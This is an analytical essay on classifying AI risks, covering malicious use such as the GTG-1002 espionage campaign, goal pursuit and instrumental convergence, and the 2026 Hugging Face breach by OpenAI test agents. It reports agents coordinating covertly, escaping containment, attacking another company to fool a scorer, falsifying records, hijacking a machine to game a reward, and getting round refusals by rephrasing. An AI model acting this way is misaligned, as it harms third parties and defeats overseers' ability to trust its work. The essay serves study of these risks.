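Yampolskiy gave examples of all three in 2015. Militaries build robot soldiers and cyberweapons. A customer could order an off-the-shelf AI to do something dangerous. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access could sabotage a system before its release, and activists who believe that all intelligent beings should be free could help an unsafe system escape from a laboratory. The differences matter for prevention because limiting access and protecting against theft would not stop a rival from building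 a harmful system from scratch.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) distinguishes only between hacking an existing system and deliberately creating an unethical one. Its discussion of abuse includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted 16 hours on Twitter in March 2016. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, include Tay in a list of AI failures that was meant to exclude intentional causes. Both choices are defensible, because some users set out to make Tay abusive and Microsoft had released a bot that strangers could teach.

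### Yampolskiy's worst case

Most AI safety research in 2015 dealt with systems that are dangerous because of poor design. Yampolskiy thought deliberate malevolence was the more important problem, for two reasons. First, a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault, which makes an AI built to do harm the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. Second, harm that the designer intends isn't open to the objection, common among critics of AI safety, that the supposed dangers are side effects of a particular implementation and may never appear in a finished system.

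The first reason would hold if a malicious designer could build any harmful system that might arise by accident, because the worst deliberate system would then be at least as bad as the worst accidental one. But a small terrorist group could not build a system that cost a large company billions, and no one can recreate a fault they don't understand. The group would have to steal the faulty system instead.

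Even if the premise is true, it concerns only the severity of harm, and risk also depends on likelihood. Suppose an accident that would kill a million people has a 1% chance, and an attack that would kill ten million has a 0.01% chance. The accident has the higher expected death toll, 10,000 against 1,000. Yampolskiy did not estimate either likelihood. Many criminals and spies also want something specific, such as money or secrets, and a system with every possible fault would be useless to them.

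His claim about defence is more convincing. A bug stays the same when engineers install a safeguard, whereas a malicious designer can study the safeguard and find a way around it. However, an AI with harmful goals might do this too, even without a malicious designer.

The second reason addresses only one critic's objection. It shows that the system would be aimed at harm, but not that it would be capable of much, since malicious engineers also write bugs. It also gives someone who denies that AGI is possible, as Nancy Cooke does, no reason to change her mind.

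It is also unclear who decides what counts as malevolent. Yampolskiy pointed out that the West would see an AI as malevolent if the Islamic State had correctly built it to enforce its law, and that the Islamic State would see a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy the same way. He thought little could prevent malevolent AI until creating it became a crime. Lawmakers would first have to distinguish malevolent AI from a slightly more effective weapon, which he considered an important research problem.

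### From possible culprits to expected attacks

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked who might build a malevolent AI. Their eleven answers include militaries, governments that want to control people, corporations seeking a monopoly, criminals and doomsday cults. They also list people who deny AI is risky and might ignore caution to prove it. Those people would be reckless but not want the harm, so they fit poorly in a paper about malice.

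The same problem affects the paper's advice on what to avoid. Pistono and Yampolskiy withheld design details that would help an attacker and instead gave general warnings, such as against releasing an untested system onto the internet or putting it in charge of power plants. They acknowledged that ill-informed designers might do these things without meaning any harm. The two conditions they discussed at length, a lack of expert oversight and secrecy, would help a careless project as well as a malicious one.

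Pistono and Yampolskiy were less sure about openness. Secret code lets a group work unobserved. Publishing the code would let more people find and fix problems, but it would also let people with little skill turn a safe AI into a dangerous one. They did not know how to resolve this conflict.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years, rather than superhuman machines. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They judged harm from the victim's point of view, so they did not have to decide whether an attacker's cause was just. They left out unintended harm, mass unemployment, and races in which no participant is malicious.

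Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change the threats to security in three ways:

- It would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper. Fraudsters who write a personal email to each victim must choose between a few convincing messages and many crude ones, and automation removes much of that choice.
- It would add new threats, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones that people could not steer by hand. Attackers could also exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
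- It would alter the typical attack, making it more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

An ordinary system that does useful work for honest customers is enough for any of these changes, so none of them requires an AGI or an AI that is itself malevolent.

### The espionage campaign

One of the 26 authors, Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2025 the company disclosed a case that partly tests the 2018 predictions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It banned the accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

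Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In its online summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full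 report, the model worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gave no formula. Counting actions understates the people's role, because a single decision to attack a ministry can set off thousands of automated requests. The summary first gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

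The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Of the three predictions, the expansion of existing threats fits the case best. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and what it built itself mostly connected those tools to the model. Spies had done this kind of work before, but a human team would have taken far longer. The case gives less support to the prediction that attacks would be harder to trace, since Anthropic could examine the attackers' accounts, although the victims could not.

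### What outsiders doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

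Others questioned how much of the work the model did. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the operation as a hybrid, in which people supervised the critical decisions and corrected the model's errors. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found it frightening that an AI had largely coordinated them.

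The missing evidence is the more serious complaint, because only Anthropic could see the conversations and it had an interest in how people interpreted them. It would gain from seeming vigilant and from its model seeming powerful, although it also had to admit that spies had used its product. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such disclosures rarely allow confident conclusions about AI's part in a trend, because something else may explain the trend. The Stack noted that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published a report, with technical indicators, on another group that it believed was using language models.

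The dispute over the model's autonomy makes little difference to the classification. The campaign was misuse whether the model did 90% of the work or half of it, because people chose the victims and wanted the secrets.

Anthropic has since reported banning 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, though that figure counts only the misuse it caught. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes some of the technical indicators that critics said the earlier report lacked. According to Anthropic, the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. This last finding supports the 2018 prediction about tracing attacks better than GTG-1002 did. The evidence still comes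 from one company, which chose its most notable cases and said that they were not typical.

The newer cases also mix the three kinds of malice. In one, criminals combined theft and misuse by stealing a victim's keys to an AI service and using them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Spies could already conduct espionage without AI, but another worry is that AI will give dangerous abilities to people who lack them, especially in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with a randomised controlled trial, in which participants are randomly assigned to receive help or not.

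They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the laboratory methods or told them which materials to choose.

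The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing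 genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is good evidence that the models of that summer did not have a very large effect on novices, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. It also does not cover people with training, a team, or more than eight weeks.

Anthropic has since weakened its own assurances. It considered its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, it said the evidence on current models was "no longer certain" and it could not give the same assurance. It had therefore put stronger restrictions on recent models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was admitting uncertainty, not reporting that the models would enable an attack. Its statement also concerns sophisticated users, whom the trial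 did not study.

Anthropic described five biological cases, all involving working scientists. In one, its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but a military institute would do the work. In another, a researcher used older models to help plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic considered that help mostly clerical.

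These cases are hard to classify as misuse, because Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same experiments might contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. Intentions may be unclear even inside a weapons programme. Anthropic cited Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Under a definition based on the user's intent, such a scientist's work would not count as misuse, though the actions of the official who gave the orders still could.

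### Obedience and misuse

If alignment means that a system does what its user intends, a perfectly aligned system will help a user who intends to spy. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests. Because Claude had this training, GTG-1002 had to lie to it about who its operators were and hide the purpose of the work.

Refusals are not always reliable. In one case from the 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude had refused to write a weekly report for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest. The user tried again with different prompts and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". In another operation, the model helped a user approach and recruit Uyghurs in Syria but declined several requests for help with covert interrogation.

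A system that nobody controls is also a risk to a malicious user. GTG-1002 lost time when the model it used invented results, and a model that pursued its own aims might expose its operators or turn on them. A general who wants to conquer a country therefore has a reason to care about alignment, though a doomsday cult has less reason because it might be satisfied with a system that harms everyone.

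Better alignment can therefore reduce one hazard and increase another, because an AGI that reliably follows instructions is less likely to escape control but more useful to whoever gives the instructions. Whether the world is safer depends on whose instructions the AGI accepts and what it will refuse.

### Misuse by those in power

Refusal training restricts users, but the developer decides what the model refuses. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so their definition excludes harm the developer intends. Pistono and Yampolskiy included powerful actors, listing corporations that break the law to destroy competitors and governments that seek hegemony. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to help states with surveillance, propaganda and repression, and were most concerned about authoritarian states.

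The 2026 report contains evidence of such use by governments. Anthropic found that a single consultant to Mali's security authorities had used Claude to engineer a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. An Iranian unit had the model analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. A Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

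The reduction in staff may matter more than the number of investigations. A ruler who wants to seize or keep power usually needs many officials, analysts and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, resign or talk to journalists. If software does their work, the ruler needs fewer people to agree. An obedient AGI could reduce that number much further, because it could replace planners and commanders as well as clerks.

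However, these cases show governments monitoring their opponents, not anyone using AI to take power. Nearly all of the operators belonged to state-aligned organisations that targeted the same dissidents and minorities as before. Under the 2018 classification, this is mainly an expansion of an existing threat.

A company's reports on misuse are also unlikely to reveal misuse by the company itself. A developer who wanted to use an AGI to gain political power would not need stolen keys or a false identity, and no outside provider could ban the account. Even well-meant decisions by developers raise a question of authority. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI must make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

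### Whether people are the real hazard

All of this is open to Catherine Burns's objection that the risk is people, not AGI. A spy who uses Claude would be a spy without it, and people do not usually classify a crime as a hazard of the tool used to commit it.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accepted much of the premise. They compared making an AGI safe to making a human safe, and noted that education, law, religion and punishment have never fully solved the second problem. But if nobody can make all people safe, it matters what dangerous people are able to do, and that is a reason to worry about the tool. The same difficulty led them to argue that a safety mechanism is not functional unless it can withstand malicious people.

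Crime-like harm can also occur without human malice. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) discusses a simulated market in which trading programs learned, by trial and reward, to place orders they would never carry out. The false orders misled other traders and made a profit, though nobody had told the programs to deceive anyone. In other cases, a person could intend a crime while a machine carries it out. King and colleagues warn that this separation makes guilt harder to prove, since criminal law often requires the same party to intend the crime and commit it. The separation may also encourage owners not to find out what their systems are doing.

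The objection is correct where AI adds nothing to what a person could already do, which can be tested by comparing people with and without it. Hong and colleagues made that comparison for novices in a laboratory and found no clear difference in how many completed the core tasks. Nobody has made it for GTG-1002, because no one ran the same campaign without Claude. Anthropic's claim that AI greatly increased the group's speed and scale is plausible, but it rests on the company's reading of its own records.

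## Goal pursuit at the expense of other domains: from the paperclip maximiser to the Hugging Face breach

An AI system that pursues its goal at the expense of other domains can cause harm that nobody wants, whereas a spy who uses an AI system wants the harm or at least accepts it. Philosophers and computer scientists first described this hazard through thought experiments and mathematics. A large, well-documented real case followed in the summer of 2026, although people disagree about how well it fits the description.

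### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The paperclip maker would turn the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal.

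An agent would resist changing its top goal because it judges the change by the goal it has now. If it wants X and could turn itself into an agent that wants Y, changing would probably mean achieving less X, so it keeps X. This argument applies only to a system with a definite top goal, which Bostrom doubted that humans have. He also found the argument reassuring, because a superintelligence that started out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly. In 2003 he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible.

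A machine clever enough to take over the earth could know that its makers did not want this and do it anyway. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by a badly worded request, but argued that it would act on that knowledge only if its goal gave it a reason to. In the same way, a tax lawyer may know exactly what parliament intended and still use a loophole.

### From paperclips to almost any goal

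The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the worry to other goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for people's safety, because each of these would help it play more or better chess. By "drive" he meant a tendency that appears unless something counteracts it, not an urge like hunger. The drives he listed included self-improvement, self-protection, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

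Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that some subgoals help with so many different final goals that most intelligent agents would pursue them, much as people with very different ambitions all want money. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence. Together with the paperclip example, it yields an argument with five premises:

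1. A highly capable system can have almost any final goal, including one that does not mention human welfare.
2. The system consistently chooses whatever serves that goal best.
3. For most goals, it helps to keep running, to keep the goal unchanged and to acquire more resources.
4. People need some of the same resources, such as land and energy.
5. The system is so powerful that people cannot stop it.

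If all five premises are true, the system will take what people need to live, even though harming them is not its goal. Critics have disputed several of the premises. For example, Hägele and colleagues found that models often fail erratically on long tasks, which counts against the assumption of consistent choice, at least for the models they tested.

The argument needs every premise to predict a catastrophe, but smaller harms can occur when far fewer of them hold. The hospital scheduler causes harm without gathering resources or overpowering anyone, so someone can reject the paperclip story and still accept that this kind of hazard exists.

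### Wrong result or ruinous cost

*Superintelligence* distinguishes two ways a goal can lead to disaster. In the first, "perverse instantiation", a system meets the literal terms of its goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. If the goal is to make people smile, the system might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the makers change the goal to making people happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

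"Infrastructure profusion" occurs when a system turns a large part of the world into equipment for its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AGI that tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, by converting all available matter into computers. A proof would be exactly what its makers had asked for, but no one would survive the process. The same page mentions an AGI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces to increase the number of smiles. This example combines the two failures, because the smiles are of the wrong kind and making them uses up everything else.

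Giving the system a limited goal does not clearly solve the problem. Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep building machinery to check. A designer could tell it to stop once it is 95% sure, which removes the reason to continue but does not rule out an extreme plan that also reaches 95%.

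### Whether most goals share subgoals

Yann LeCun has long rejected the idea that an intelligent machine would seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their account, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that competed with one another, and a machine without that history would have no survival instinct.

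Omohundro's argument does not depend on instinct, so this objection works against films about resentful robots but not against him. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. In an online debate with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that only an incompetent engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way of adding new ones when it misbehaved. The dispute then becomes an engineering question of whether designers would know which safeguards to add and could add them in time.

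The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow made a more technical criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. Such an agent is as likely to want an outcome in which it has few resources as one in which it has many. Gallow found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more options later. He found no tendency towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

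Alexander Turner and colleagues had already studied the tendency to keep options open in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, an agent might face a choice between a left path, where it shuts down, and a right path, which leads to a choice of three other outcomes. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, its favourite lies on the right three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, the best strategy for most reward functions (the formulas that score an agent's behaviour) is to keep options available.

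Their theorems are limited to agents that act optimally in simplified environments, whereas real models act imperfectly in more complex ones. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the requirement of optimal behaviour, but "most" still refers to a count of possible reward functions, and training does not pick one at random. Keeping options open also need not hurt anyone, since it includes a traveller buying a flexible ticket as well as a general seizing a port.

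Defenders of the thesis can reply that goals are not random in practice, because developers train AI systems for work that customers will pay for. Much of that work consists of long tasks with many obstacles, and money, computing power and access to other systems would help with a large share of it. This claim is more modest than Bostrom's thesis because it covers only the goals people actually give to machines, and it needs evidence from real systems.

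### What happens to things the goal leaves out

Even a system that never seeks power can damage whatever its objective omits. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that an objective function, the formula a system optimises, is a proxy for what people want, and that a model cannot distinguish the two. For instance, software that predicts where crime is most likely optimises a proxy for its supposed purpose.

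*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such a proxy becomes harmful. Its model contains a human, a robot and a world with L attributes the human values. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the robot from raising all of them forever. The human gives the robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then raises its score on this objective step by step until the limits allow no further increase.

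Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum of the four:

U = A + B + C + D, subject to A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The constraint represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only A + B. The following table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

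| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped. Revenue and engagement start low, so the site gains more from raising them than it loses in diversity and well-being. After the midpoint, further gains are smaller than the losses they cause, but the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

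Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an AI system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. For example, if the objective included advertising but not diversity, a system with any diversity left could still trade it for more advertising, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the losses have no limit, meaning that the robot will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. The first is that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each extra hour of video is worth less and takes up more of a person's day. The second is that some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough to bring utility below that level. The example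 in the table does not meet the second condition because well-being cannot fall below zero, so utility never drops below 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. One is to require the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This would be hard to do when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown, and it can also prevent improvement. In the table, diversity and well-being already use most of the resources at the start, so the system could not improve anything.

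The other remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. At each point, the human tells the robot to work on the attributes that bring the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the human should switch the robot off. This works only if the robot does not waste resources. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice would be never to start it.

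The model therefore gives some support to LeCun's confidence that engineers could add terms to an objective. But the guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react and does not interfere with the updates. A system with the drives Omohundro described would interfere. The human must also know which attributes matter most at each moment, although the problem arose because nobody could write down everything that matters.

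The main theorem's assumptions also limit where it applies. The human in the model can act only through the robot, whereas users of a bad website can leave and regulators can fine its owner. The robot never stops at a good enough result. The theorem also concerns the long run and does not predict when the decline will begin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left several complications for later work, including people who are unsure what they want and groups whose members want different things.

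### An AGI that runs the roads

Scott McLean's example of an AGI that manages road transport, from the 2023 article by Salmon and colleagues, illustrates the practical choices. Suppose the system must choose among four plans, which an engineer has scored out of 10 for traffic flow, safety and low emissions. The scores are invented.

| Plan | Throughput | Safety | Low emissions | Total, all three | Total without safety | Total without safety, but with a safety floor of 6 |
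|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Better-timed signals | 6 | 9 | 6 | **21** | 12 | 12 |
| Vehicles closer together | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 14 | **14** |
| No stops or pedestrian crossings | 10 | 1 | 8 | 19 | **18** | Ruled out |

The system chooses better-timed signals if traffic flow, lower emissions and safety count equally. If safety has no weight, it removes stops and crossings. Traffic then flows freely and emissions fall because no vehicles idle at junctions, so the results on those two goals would be excellent.

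A safety floor of 6 rules out that plan. But the system has no reason to keep safety above the floor, so it moves vehicles closer together, which makes the roads less safe than they are now. If the city raises the floor to 7, the current level, the system again chooses better-timed signals.

When all three goals count, the plan without crossings loses by only two points, so a slightly larger gain elsewhere could outweigh a near-total loss of safety. Setting a minimum safety score would prevent this, but it would protect only what somebody thought to measure, and none of the columns records whether a child can walk to school.

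### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a separate investigation conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, each agent could use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet.

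Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the service. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.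 METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR inferred the agents' motives from their actions, messages and written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct flag for any of their tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained improperly. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it.

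Hundreds of agents had attacked another company to get past this check, but according to METR, OpenAI had never implemented it. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

OpenAI explains the behaviour somewhat differently, as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward. It says the agents were looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) had similarly reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers and had no malicious intent.

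Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test that they could not pass honestly, but they differ on whether the agents wanted answers or a way to deceive the scorer. METR's account better explains why agents that could already calculate the flags kept going. The agents may also have wanted answers, since METR described deceiving the scorer as the primary motive, not the only one. OpenAI also reported that agents downloaded private files from CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark.

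The agents are not a particularly good example of a machine with one fixed goal. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings, which may explain the behaviour, but METR did not investigate how it arose.

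The breach is still evidence about shared subgoals. Agents with a narrow aim acquired passwords, internet access, outside computing power and control over other machines. Their activity against Hugging Face dropped after many runs had ended and the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer, which suggests that they valued access as a means to their aim. They showed less sign of self-preservation, since several agents crashed their own runs to benefit the group. Generalising too far from a hacking test would also be a mistake, because breaking into computers is the skill being tested.

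The investigation's limited scope leaves other uncertainties. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the official period started on 26 June, but that almost all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigation's terms also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

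METR also had more than a thousand very long records to read in six days, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, although more skilful falsifications would have been harder to find.

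### Fault, harmful goal or failed containment

Some of the causes were ordinary design faults, including the impossible tasks and training that had rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular date and hour. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

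Containment had also failed repeatedly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had built a similar message board during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an internal service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

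Failed containment let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The company's technical report describes the breach as an outlier that required a rare combination of events. This is only partly reassuring because, according to the same report, cheating had increased during training.

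Better tasks, better training or a sealed environment might each have prevented the breach, but not all of them would have changed the agents' behaviour. In a sealed environment the agents would still have tried to cheat, and with solvable tasks they would have kept the same habits until they met another obstacle. Goal pursuit at the expense of other domains is therefore the best single description of the case. The agents were competent and were trying to pass a test, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect. It was not misuse, because nobody directed them to attack the company.

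Unlike the hospital scheduler's goal, which omits the patients it harms, ExploitGym's instructions did limit the agents' methods. The agents understood the limit and looked for ways around it, probably because their training had not given such limits enough weight. More explicit instructions may still help. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the company's public products.

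### Whether this is a kind of malfunction

In Bostrom's original account, the paperclip maximiser is a malfunction. Well-meaning programmers make a "big mistake" in designing the machine's goals, which is dysfunctional design in the ordinary sense. Official classifications that list loss of control among malfunctions are consistent with this view.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) puts the categories the other way round, calling an AI misaligned whenever the reward function behind its choices differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By this definition, the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described and the reversed reward of 2019 are all cases of misalignment. Whether harmful goals are a kind of malfunction or many malfunctions are a kind of misalignment therefore depends on which term an author defines more broadly.

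There are practical reasons to distinguish design faults from incomplete objectives. OpenAI could correct the reversed reward by fixing the code, but an objective that omits some of what people value may have no complete version, because nobody can list everything people value. If every incomplete objective counted as a design fault, nearly all AI systems would be faulty, and the term would not help engineers decide which ones to repair.

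A system with a harmful goal may also work against its own correction. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, though the reasoning it saw was always about deceiving the scoring program, not people.

Whether harm grows with ability is a less reliable test for separating the categories. Greater ability would make a paperclip maximiser more dangerous, but it would also have made the model with the reversed reward more harmful. That model's behaviour was caused by a malfunction, but its harm would grow with ability like that of a system with a harmful goal.

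Where the category belongs therefore depends on the purpose of the classification. An investigator assigning responsibility for the breach can reasonably call it a design fault, because OpenAI chose the training, the test and the environment. But an engineer trying to prevent another breach needs a separate category, because fixing only the impossible tasks would not change the agents' habits.

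## Sorting by cause: Yampolskiy's matrix and the MIT AI Risk Repository

People can classify the Hugging Face breach differently depending on which cause they focus on. Classifying by cause is meant to prevent this by applying the same questions to every case. Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix sorts dangerous systems by how and when they became dangerous. The MIT AI Risk Repository later turned the matrix into three questions and applied them to nearly 1,500 risks from the literature.

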